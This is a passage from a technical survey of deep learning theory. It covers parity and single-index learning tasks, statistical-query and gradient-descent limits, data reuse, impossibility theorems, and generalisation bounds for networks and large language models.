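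There is also no single distribution to describe, because people choose what to train on. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and others in which carefully selecting examples made the loss fall faster than a power law. An exponent measured on unselected text may not apply to the selected text that companies use.

### From loss to abilities

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not determine what the model can do. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test are answers to arithmetic problems. One model has a loss of 3 on these tokens and gives the right answer a probability of about 5%, while another has a loss of 1 and gives it about 37%. This difference lowers the second model's overall loss by only 0.02. If the second model is slightly worse on the other tokens, the two can have the same overall loss but very different abilities in arithmetic.

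Models with similar scaling exponents can likewise differ in what they can do. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several standard results for language models using two-layer transformers with a context window of only 100 tokens. The exponent for model size was 0.365, close to Chinchilla's 0.347, and the best split of compute between model size and data was also similar. But these models cannot answer a question about anything more than 100 tokens back.

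The theory of separate skills comes closest to predicting new capabilities, because it gives the order in which a model acquires skills. Nam and colleagues made their predictions for parity tasks this way, but they had chosen the tasks and their frequencies themselves. In natural text, the skills are hard to find from the loss. With α = 1/3, skill number 1,000 accounts for about 0.003% of the original loss, too little to notice on a loss curve even if it is the skill that someone cares about. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* cites predicting new capabilities as a reason to want better forecasts, but an extrapolated score can help only with abilities that someone already tests for.

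## Hidden rules: how much data and computation training needs

A network may lack a skill because its training data don't determine the skill, or because gradient descent would take too long to find it. These two causes are hard to separate in natural text, because nobody can write down the skills it involves. Theorists therefore invent tasks in which they know the rule behind the labels (the desired outputs) and the network has to find it. In the two tasks they study most, the label depends either on a few hidden bits of the input or on one hidden direction.

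### Hidden parities

In a hidden parity task, each input is a list of n random bits, and the label indicates whether an unknown set of k of those bits contains an even number of ones. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 possible sets of three and about 1.19 billion sets of six.

Very few examples are enough to determine the set. A wrong set predicts the label correctly on half of all inputs, so each new example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 27 examples, an average of 0.001 wrong sets of three are left. For sets of six, it takes 40 examples to reach the same average.

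Finding the set takes more work. A computer could try all 1.19 billion sets, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, is much faster. Each label gives one equation in 100 unknowns, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so slightly more than 100 examples and about a million operations are enough. This method fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that the number of steps any method needs then grows like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Some cryptographic schemes rely on this.

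Parities are hard to learn by gradient descent because a guess that includes most of the right bits predicts the label no better than a guess that includes none of them. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3. The parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 matches the label on exactly half of all inputs, and so does the parity of bits 7, 8 and 9.

The gradient does contain a faint signal, which *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calculates for a single neuron. Each bit is +1 or −1, so the label y is the product of the k hidden bits. The neuron adds up all the bits, each with weight 1, and its output f(x) is the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is −y f(x). The average gradient for weight i is then minus the average of y xᵢ, counting only inputs with a positive total. If bit i is hidden, xᵢ cancels its copy in y and leaves a product of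 k − 1 bits. Otherwise, y xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. Longer products correlate more weakly with the sign of the total, so the weights of the hidden bits have larger gradients than the rest.

The table gives the size of this signal for 101 bits, since an odd number avoids ties. Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gradient, so an average over B examples has a random error of about 0.7/√B. The last column shows how many examples are needed to reduce the error to the size of the signal.

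| Hidden bits | Possible sets | Average gradient for a hidden bit | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 0.040 | 316 |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 0.00040 | 3.1 million |
| 6 | 1.27 billion | 0.000012 | 3.2 billion |

In general the signal shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples.

### Learning by statistical queries

The calculation covers one neuron with one choice of weights. A more general argument uses the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model the learner chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the source with an error of up to τ. It never receives individual examples. Gradients are averages too, so theorists use the model as a stand-in for gradient descent.

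The answer to a query depends on the hidden set only through the label's correlation with some function of the input. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with that function add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ. For every other parity, the answer for zero correlation is accurate enough, so that answer rules out at most 1/τ² sets. If τ is 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 sets, so finding a hidden set of six bits out of 100 can take nearly 12 million queries. Gaussian elimination is not subject to this limit because it uses individual examples exactly.

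The error in a real training step comes from the random choice of examples, whereas the statistical query model allows an adversary to choose the error. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal connection between training steps and statistical queries tenuous and list problems for which the model overstates the difficulty of learning by gradient descent. A lower bound on queries is good evidence, but not proof, that training will be difficult.

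### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network designs on parities of two to four bits among 10, 20 or 30 input bits. For every combination of design, loss function, initialisation and batch size, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. In most designs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

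Several findings contradict the apparent explanation that training is a random search that eventually succeeds by chance. A random search is most likely to succeed at the start, yet Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million runs. Widening the network should speed up a random search in proportion, but the benefit levelled off. Runs that shared the same initial weights also took similar times, even when they trained on different examples.

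During the plateau the weights were in fact changing steadily. The largest change in any weight since initialisation kept growing while the loss stayed flat. Barak and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that they could solve. Divide 100 bits into four groups of 25, with one hidden bit in each group, and let the network multiply together one weighted sum from each group. With the loss −y f(x), the average gradient is zero for the 96 irrelevant weights. If every weight starts at 1, the four relevant weights stay equal to one another, and gradient flow gives

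dw/dt = w³, so w = 1/√(1 − 2t).

The weight w becomes infinite at t = 0.5. After 75% of that time, w has only doubled, and the output still has the wrong sign on 49.5% of inputs. After 96% of the time, w is 5 and the error rate is about 38%. The error rate then falls to zero in the last 4% of the time.

The theory is less complete for ordinary networks. The proof for two-layer networks needs specially chosen initial weights and about n^k examples in every batch, but the experiments worked even with one example per step. In larger tasks, training time also grew faster than the power law that fitted the small ones. The mechanism seems well established, but it can't yet be used to predict training times reliably. A flat loss curve is still poor evidence that a network is learning nothing, though detecting progress before the loss falls requires knowing which quantity to measure.

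### One hidden direction

In the second task, the input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers and the label is y = g(u·x), where u is an unknown vector of length 1 and g is a fixed function of one number. This is a teacher-student task with a single neuron as the teacher. Since u has d components, about d examples are enough in principle.

Suppose the learner is one neuron with the same function g and weights w of length 1, so it only has to find the direction. Its overlap with the hidden direction is m = w·u. A random start gives an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

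The growth of m depends on the information exponent k of g, which is the lowest degree above zero of a Hermite polynomial that correlates with g. Hermite polynomials are the uncorrelated polynomials from the fixed-feature theory, and the first three after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The exponent is 1 for g(z) = z, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. For z³ it is 1, because z³ correlates with z.

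*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) showed that the average loss is a constant minus a sum of powers of m, the lowest of which is mᵏ. Near the start of training, gradient descent therefore pushes m upwards at a rate proportional to m^(k−1). Ignoring constant factors, the push at m = 0.01 is 1 for k = 1, 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.0001 for k = 3.

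We can estimate the data requirement from this. One-pass gradient descent uses each example once, so the number of steps T is also the number of examples. Suppose each step moves m by εm^(k−1) on average, plus a random amount of about ε. The random amounts add up to about ε√T, which must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, so ε can be at most 1/√(dT). For the steady push to double the initial overlap, εT must reach d^((k−2)/2). Substituting the largest allowed ε gives

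T ≈ d^(k−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this estimate is correct up to logarithmic factors when k is at least 3. One-pass training needs about d examples when k = 1 and about d log d when k = 2. In 10,000 dimensions, it therefore needs about 100 million examples to learn z³ − 3z, for which k = 3, although about 10,000 examples contain enough information.

Training uses nearly all of these examples to reach the first noticeable overlap. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples to learn z³ − 3z from a random start, but 1.5 million were enough when they started at an overlap of 0.5.

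The proof keeps the weights at length 1, but ordinary training does not. Barzilai and Shamir removed this restriction and proved the d^(k−1) lower bound for a broad set of networks trained by ordinary one-pass gradient descent. They showed that when the average gradient is weak, the weights move much like a random walk, with no tendency to line up with u.

### Using the same example twice

For a time, the information exponent seemed to measure how hard a rule is for gradient descent in general to learn. The gradient of a squared loss depends on the label only through its product with functions of the input, and any efficient statistical-query method with that restriction needs about d^(k/2) examples. Abbe and others conjectured in 2023 that gradient descent could not beat this limit even if it reused its data.

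The conjecture turned out to be false. The function y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x, illustrates why. The average of yx is zero, so it gives no information about the hidden direction u, but the average of y³x is 324u. A learner that could cube the labels would therefore need only about d examples. A single gradient step on the squared loss can't cube the labels, but taking two steps on the same example can.

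Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with a neuron σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0. Keeping only the part of the gradient that involves the label, the first step moves the weights to ησ′(0)yx. The second step on the same example then adds

η y σ′(ησ′(0)|x|²y) x.

The label now also appears inside σ′. If σ′(s) contains a multiple of s², the second step contains a multiple of y³x, which on average points along u. A new example would not have this effect, because in high dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the old one, so the first step hardly changes the neuron's response to it.

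Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on one batch of about d examples can find directions that one-pass training misses. They simulated z³ − 3z in 5,000 dimensions with batches of 15,000 examples. After two steps on the same batch, the weights clearly overlapped with the hidden direction, but training on new batches produced no clear overlap. Their proof holds the output layer fixed and shows only that the network finds the direction. Lee and colleagues went further and proved that a two-layer network can reach a low test error for any polynomial g with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. This second proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, which is not how engineers train networks, but Lee and colleagues saw the same advantage in a network of 1,024 ordinary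 neurons.

The next table shows how much data z³ − 3z requires under different premises, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Examples | In 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel that treats all directions alike | d³ | 1 trillion |
| One-pass gradient descent | d² | 100 million |
| Best use of labels only in products with functions of the input | d^1.5 | 1 million |
| Gradient descent that reuses examples | d | 10,000 |

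The theorems about one-pass training remain true, but the limit they describe comes largely from the premise that each example appears only once, rather than from gradient descent itself. Language models train on most documents about once, but documents share phrases and facts, so it is unclear whether a premise of single use or of reuse suits them better. Dandi and colleagues suggest that correlations between examples in different batches may have a similar effect to reusing examples.

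### What reuse cannot remove

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that the remaining barrier depends on the generative exponent k*, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. When k* is above 2, every efficient statistical-query method needs about d^(k*/2) examples, and the paper gives an algorithm that succeeds with that many. Polynomials always have a k* of 1 or 2, but the paper also constructs smooth functions with every possible value of k*. For a function with k* = 6, these methods need about d³ examples, although d would be enough for a search without time limits.

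Symmetric rules are a milder exception. If g(z) = g(−z), the directions u and −u produce identical labels, so no transformation of the labels can favour one of them, and k* is at least 2. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied z² and a version of it truncated to limit its size. For the truncated version, reusing the full dataset at every step cut the number of examples needed from about d log d to about d. For plain z², when training maximises the correlation between output and label, reuse gave no such reduction, because a few examples with very large labels dominate the gradient.

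The benefit of reusing data also depends on the learning rate η. In the second step, the size of the y³ term relative to the ordinary term is proportional to η², so a learning rate 100 times smaller makes the y³ term 10,000 times weaker by comparison. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that when the first of the two steps is too small, the data requirement returns to the one set by the information exponent. They also found a one-pass method that needs less data than this for some rules. It updates the output layer with a large learning rate before updating the first layer, which introduces y².

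Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best proven results for gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow on a fixed dataset continually reuses every example. Dandi and colleagues expected gradient flow to share the benefits of reuse. If Tsiolis and colleagues are right that large steps are important, treating training as gradient flow can hide the effect that makes a rule learnable.

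According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), heavy label noise can also create a large gap between the amount of data needed in principle and the amount that efficient algorithms need, even for rules whose exponents look favourable.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some theorems look like obstacles to any theory of training, but each has a narrower scope than a short summary of it suggests.

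In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of three neurons is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each with two possible output values, and the problem is to decide whether any weights classify every example in an arbitrary list correctly. If NP-complete problems have no efficient general solution, as most computer scientists believe, every training method fails or takes very long on some lists. The theorem doesn't show that such lists occur in practice, and it is about a very small network, whereas networks in the fixed-feature theory have so many neurons that gradient descent can fit every example.

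Other results apply to simple random inputs. Barzilai and Shamir proved that one-pass gradient descent on two-layer networks cannot learn certain rapidly oscillating functions that depend on only one direction in the input, unless the number of examples grows faster than any power of d. In 2021 Song, Zadik and Bruna had proved a stronger result for Gaussian inputs and slightly noisy labels: any efficient method for learning such functions, whether or not it uses gradients, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that underlie some modern cryptography. Small networks can closely approximate these functions, so the difficulty lies in finding the weights. But the structure of these functions is about as well hidden as a message in cipher, and there is little reason to think that this is true of the labels of photographs.

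Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. For each such algorithm, they construct a network of moderate size with specially chosen initial weights. When trained on one example at a time, the network learns whatever the algorithm would learn, because the initial weights encode the algorithm and the training steps run it. Such a network can learn a parity of any number of bits, which no efficient statistical-query method can do. Barzilai and Shamir describe the network used for parities as highly synthetic. The result also depends on precise gradients from single examples. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent cannot efficiently learn parities if each step uses a slightly noisy average over a large batch.

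This theorem is encouraging about what gradient descent can do, but it also shows how hard training is to predict in general. A theory that predicted the result of training for every architecture and every initialisation would also have to predict the output of every efficient learning algorithm. Theorists therefore need an assumption about the initial weights, usually that they are chosen at random.

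In 2019, Shai Ben-David and others described a learning problem that the standard axioms of mathematics can prove neither solvable nor unsolvable. An unknown source produces numbers between 0 and 1 but uses only finitely many different values. After seeing a sample, the learner must name a finite set of numbers that will contain most future draws. Whether any rule for choosing the set can succeed depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers, which the axioms leave open. A computer can store only finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, so a learner on a computer can name all of them and the problem disappears. The theorem is also about whether a suitable mathematical function exists, and does not involve gradient descent.

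None of these theorems concerns typical cases, so they leave room for predictions about typical networks on natural data. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful precedent. The 3-SAT problem is to assign true or false to a set of variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. It is NP-hard, yet methods from physics can predict from the ratio of conditions to variables alone whether a large random instance has a solution. This is possible because the prediction concerns the average over many instances and doesn't solve any particular one.

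A derivation can also make a useful prediction that training will fail. The gradient calculation for parities implies that training that neuron on a million examples will not identify six hidden bits.

The comparison with 3-SAT is incomplete, however, because physicists know exactly how their random instances are generated, whereas nobody can write down the process that generates natural images or text. 3-SAT shows that a theory of typical cases is possible even when the worst cases are hard, but it can't show that natural data are regular enough for such a theory to work.

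### Sensitivity to small changes

Even on an easy task, the result of a training run may depend on details too fine to predict. In 2024 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained a small network with one hidden layer many times, varying the learning rates of its two layers, and mapped which pairs of rates made training diverge. The boundary between success and failure was a fractal, with new detail appearing as he zoomed in over more than ten orders of magnitude. Close to the boundary, a change in the tenth digit of a learning rate can therefore decide whether training fails. Well away from it, such changes don't affect whether training diverges, so an engineer who needs only a safe learning rate can ignore them.

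Small changes also matter in runs that succeed. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) found that extremely small changes to the weights early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs drift apart. The effect shrank quickly when the changes were made later in training. Distance between weights is weak evidence of a real difference, because two neurons can swap places without changing what the network computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore also matched up the neurons before comparing the networks, and measured how far the loss rose along the path between the two sets of weights. They conclude that small changes can lead training to distinct minima of the loss.

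Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its result with much less work than running it step by step. His standard example is Rule 30, a very simple rule for repeatedly updating a row of black and white cells, which produces a pattern for which nobody knows a formula. In a 2024 essay he argued that machine learning succeeds by picking out useful pieces of irreducible computation, and that we should therefore not expect a simple account of how a trained network works.

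Wolfram may be right about many details of trained networks, but his argument rests on examples and analogies, not on a proof about gradient descent. Some training runs are reducible, such as those of the deep linear networks that have been solved exactly. He also accepts that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, such as the pressure of a gas.

Averages over training behave similarly in many experiments. The central flow predicted the smoothed loss curve of networks whose individual swings were chaotic. Keller Jordan reported in 2023 that repeated runs of standard image classifiers can differ noticeably in their scores on a particular test set, but hardly differ in accuracy on the source of those images. Independent mistakes could explain both findings. If each run makes its mistakes independently on 10,000 test images, with an average error rate of 6%, the scores typically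 vary by at most about 0.24 percentage points, though two runs could still disagree about hundreds of images.

An average over runs is less useful when the runs fall into separate groups. When networks are trained on a hidden parity, half might have reached 100% accuracy by a certain step while the rest are still at 50%. The average is then 75%, which describes none of them. A theory would have to predict the share of runs that have succeeded by that step. Barak and colleagues' experiments suggest that whether a run has succeeded by then depends largely on its initial weights.

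## Guarantees on test error from the training data

Predicting a network's typical test error requires a description of the data's source, which nobody has for photographs or text. A generalisation bound needs no such description. It is an upper limit on the test error, calculated from the training data and the trained network, that holds with high probability whatever the source. Its main assumption is that the training examples and future examples are drawn independently from the same source. Because the limit must hold for every source, it is often above 100% for a large network, or no lower than the error from guessing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous.

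### Counting bits

If a single classification rule is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its training error is an average over n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from its expected value, which here is the test error. The probability that the test error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). For n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and ε = 0.005 (half a percentage point), this bound is about 5%.

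Training breaks this argument because it chooses the rule after seeing the data, and among many rules some will fit by luck. The remedy is to allow for every rule that training might have chosen. At most 2^C rules have a description of C bits, so the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is at most 2^C e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

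test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The coding scheme must not depend on the training data. Descriptions may differ in length, provided that none is the beginning of another. A rule with a C-bit description is then allotted a failure probability of 2^(−C)δ, where δ is the total permitted, and these allotments add up to at most δ.

With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, a network with a million 32-bit weights has C = 32 million, and the last term is 13.6, so the bound guarantees only that the test error is at most 1,360%. If the same network can be described in 10,000 bits, the term is 0.24. The term depends on the length of the description, not on the number of weights itself, and it stays below 1 if the description takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

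### Networks that fit random labels

Older bounds depend on capacity, the variety of labellings that a family of functions can produce. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, is how well the family's best function fits random labels. If capacity is low compared with the number of examples, the gap between training and test error must be small.

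Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks have low capacity in this sense. They trained a small version of Inception, an image network, on CIFAR-10. With 1.65 million weights and no explicit regularisation, it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The network still reached 100% on the training set but scored 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance for ten classes. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

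This makes any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples too loose to be useful. The bound must hold for random labels, where the gap was 90 percentage points, so it must be at least about 0.9. It is the same for the real labels, where the gap was 14 points. The objection also applies to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss, because its definition takes the worst case over all labels.

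Explicit regularisation does not explain why networks generalise well either, since adding weight decay and randomly cropped images raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The number of weights does not explain it, since a fully connected network with 1.74 million weights also fitted all the real labels but scored 52% on the test images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalises well although it has no simple family of functions to choose from.

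According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images, as well as memorising the labels. Pretraining on random labels sometimes helped a network learn real labels for new images, and sometimes hindered it because the later layers had become too specialised.

### A good classifier with a vacuous bound

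The bit-counting argument bounds the gap for every function in a family at once, an approach theorists call uniform convergence. A natural response to the random-label experiment is to shrink the family to the functions that gradient descent finds on the data in question. Many bounds from the following years did this using measures such as how far the weights had moved from their initialisation.

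Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first found that such bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, using one example per training step. As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), but two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the weight measures in them grew. With 16 times as much data, the error was about 3.3 times smaller and the bounds were more than 6 times larger. The problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

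They then built an example in which shrinking the family cannot help. Each input has a signal part, 2yu, and a noise part, z. The label y is +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/n. The noise z consists of D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each of the n training examples. Its weights are then 2nu for the signal and the sum of yᵢzᵢ for the noise.

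The table shows this calculation for 1,000 examples and a million noise components. The classifier's output is multiplied by the correct label, so a positive total means the answer is correct.

| Input | Contribution of signal | Contribution of noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

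The classifier is wrong on about 0.004% of new examples, since the noise has to outweigh the signal by four standard deviations. It is wrong on every training example whose noise has been reversed, because each example's own noise is part of the weights. Gaussian noise is as likely as its opposite, so this reversed set is as plausible a sample as the real training set.

A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every pairing of a learned classifier with a training set from some collection of total probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, a random training set falls outside the collection at most 5% of the time, and so does its reversed version, so both are inside it at least 90% of the time. A classifier trained on the original set has almost no test error but 100% error on the reversed one, so the bound must be nearly 1, even if every classifier in the family has tiny test error.

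Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network, which had 100,000 hidden neurons, learned the task well, and its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points. Its boundary between the classes bent around each training point, in regions where a new point would almost never fall. This resembles the harmless overfitting in the fixed-feature theory, where the fitted noise is spread so thinly that it hardly affects new inputs.

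The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit both how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on a sample and how much better. A guarantee needs only the first limit. The theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter see no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. It might also not apply to arguments from a weaker kind of stability, or to training with explicit regularisation. Setting all the classifier's noise weights to zero does produce a good bound, because it leaves a classifier with very few weights, and the test error is low. But the bound applies only to the altered classifier, and the theorem shows that in this example nobody can extend it to the original.

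The direct calculation in the table's first row avoids this problem by averaging over the noise in a new example, so it does not need to account for an unlucky pairing of classifier and sample.

### No bound is tight for everything

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked whether any formula could be close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. A small example suggests why none can. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, a network that can label them in any way, and 500 training examples, all of which it fits. Its test error is zero if its labels for the other inputs happen to be right, but about 25% or more if the true labels of those inputs were set by coin flips. The training data and the trained network are identical in the two cases, so a formula that uses only these gives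 the same value for both and is wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues prove this limit for any family whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples. The failures make up at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and source. Letting the formula depend on the algorithm helps only partly. If an algorithm learns a suitable subset of the parity functions, no formula can estimate its test error to within 25 percentage points for every source.

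They conclude that a bound can be tight throughout only under suitable assumptions about the data source or the algorithm, and that many published bounds lack such assumptions. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which bounds their first theorem covers. The theorems do not rule out a bound that is tight on natural data and loose elsewhere, but such a bound must be built to favour some networks over others.

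### Paying only for what training learned

PAC-Bayes bounds express that preference as a probability distribution P over networks, called the prior, which must not depend on the training examples. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Training then produces a second distribution Q, and the network draws its weights from Q each time it makes a prediction. In one common form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

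average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior P. If Q puts all its probability on a single network, and the prior gives that network probability 2^(−C), then the divergence is C ln 2 and the bound matches the earlier one except for a slightly larger logarithm.

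Spreading Q out reduces the number of bits in the bound. Suppose the prior for a weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and training moves the weight to 0.1. If the network works only when this weight is accurate to about 0.001, the weight contributes 9.3 bits. If the network still works with random errors of about 0.5 in the weight, the weight contributes 0.5 bits. The bound is therefore better for networks in flat regions of the loss, where changing the weights barely raises the loss.

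The same reasoning applies to random labels. In a ten-class task, each random label contains 3.3 bits of information. Anyone with the images and a network that reproduces the labels could recover every label, so the network's description must almost always take at least 3.3 bits per example. That is above the limit of 2.9 bits, so the bound is vacuous, as it has to be for random labels. Real labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may have a much shorter description.

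In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to get a non-vacuous bound on test error for a network with far more weights than training examples. They trained a network with about 470,000 weights on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then adjusted a Gaussian distribution around the weights to minimise the bound. The bound was about 16%, and the measured test error of the randomised network was about 3%. The same procedure gave a bound above 100% when the labels were random.

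### Bounds for language models

Language models pose two further problems. The tokens in a document are not independent examples, and the loss has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solved the first problem by counting each document as one example, and the second by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which caps the loss.

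They also had to compress the model heavily, by training only a small set of numbers that determine the changes to all the adjusted weights. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the bound on the loss for new documents was 12.12 bits per token. The measured loss was 10.53, and uniform guessing gives 15.62. The bound guarantees a typical probability of about 1 in 4,500 for the correct token, compared with a measured 1 in 1,500. The same architecture trained normally had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, or about 1 in 20, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from uniform guessing. The model with the guarantee was far worse than the one people would use, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

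*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds that count tokens instead of documents as data points. Each token is a fresh draw from the source given everything before it, so the running sum of the differences between actual and expected losses is a martingale, meaning that its expected change at each step is zero. Counting billions or trillions of tokens allows a much longer description of the model, so it is enough to round the weights after normal training. The bounds in the table are for models rounded in this way.

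| Model | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Bound on wrong first guesses | Uniform guessing, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 74.8% | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5% | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.5% | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% | 14.97 |

The largest LLaMA2 model is the best of the three but has the worst bound, because the penalty for its description is larger. At 2 bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, and assuming that the mixing caps the loss at about 19 bits, the penalty is roughly 1.2 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.8 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Each bound exceeds the compressed model's training loss by about this penalty.

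The bounds certify more than knowledge of common words and pairs. Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same kind of bound for tables of token frequencies, and the best result was 10.5 bits, from a table that used one previous token. Tables with longer contexts had worse bounds because they took too many bits to store.

However, these bounds apply only to the average loss when the contexts are those in the sampled text and only the next token is drawn afresh. Unlike the test loss, this quantity doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it still reflects generalisation, because the next token is often hard to predict even in a known context. They also report that an estimate of it had a 98% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across several sizes of GPT-2, but this is weak support because almost any measure of quality improves with model size.

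In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound on this quantity. When the loss on each token stays close to its expected value, the average loss converges faster, and the main penalty becomes proportional to the description length per token rather than to its square root. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, at checkpoints where each had seen about 20 tokens per weight. In their worked example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per weight, the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), the training loss is about 2 and the vacuous level is about 11. The actual gap is extremely small for models that see their data about once, so nearly all of the 1.8 is slack.

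If tokens per weight and bits per weight stay fixed, the largest part of that penalty doesn't shrink as models grow. Finzi and colleagues therefore also used the training curve to estimate how much a model has learned. For each token, they took the loss when it first appeared in training, subtracted the final model's loss on it, and added up the differences. If the data term of the loss is B/D^β after D tokens, this total per token is β/(1 − β) times that term. With the Chinchilla value of β = 0.367, it is 0.58 times the data term and shrinks with it as the data grow. At the sizes they tested, this estimate gave worse bounds than counting bits, but they expect it to give better ones for models with more than about 20 or 30 billion weights.

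Other recent bounds are looser or cover less. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the features a model uses. It reports a bound of 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing. With a smaller calibration set, the bound rises to 15.42. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) bounds the average over training sets and includes tests on a classifier added to a language model, but its bounds loosen as networks get deeper.

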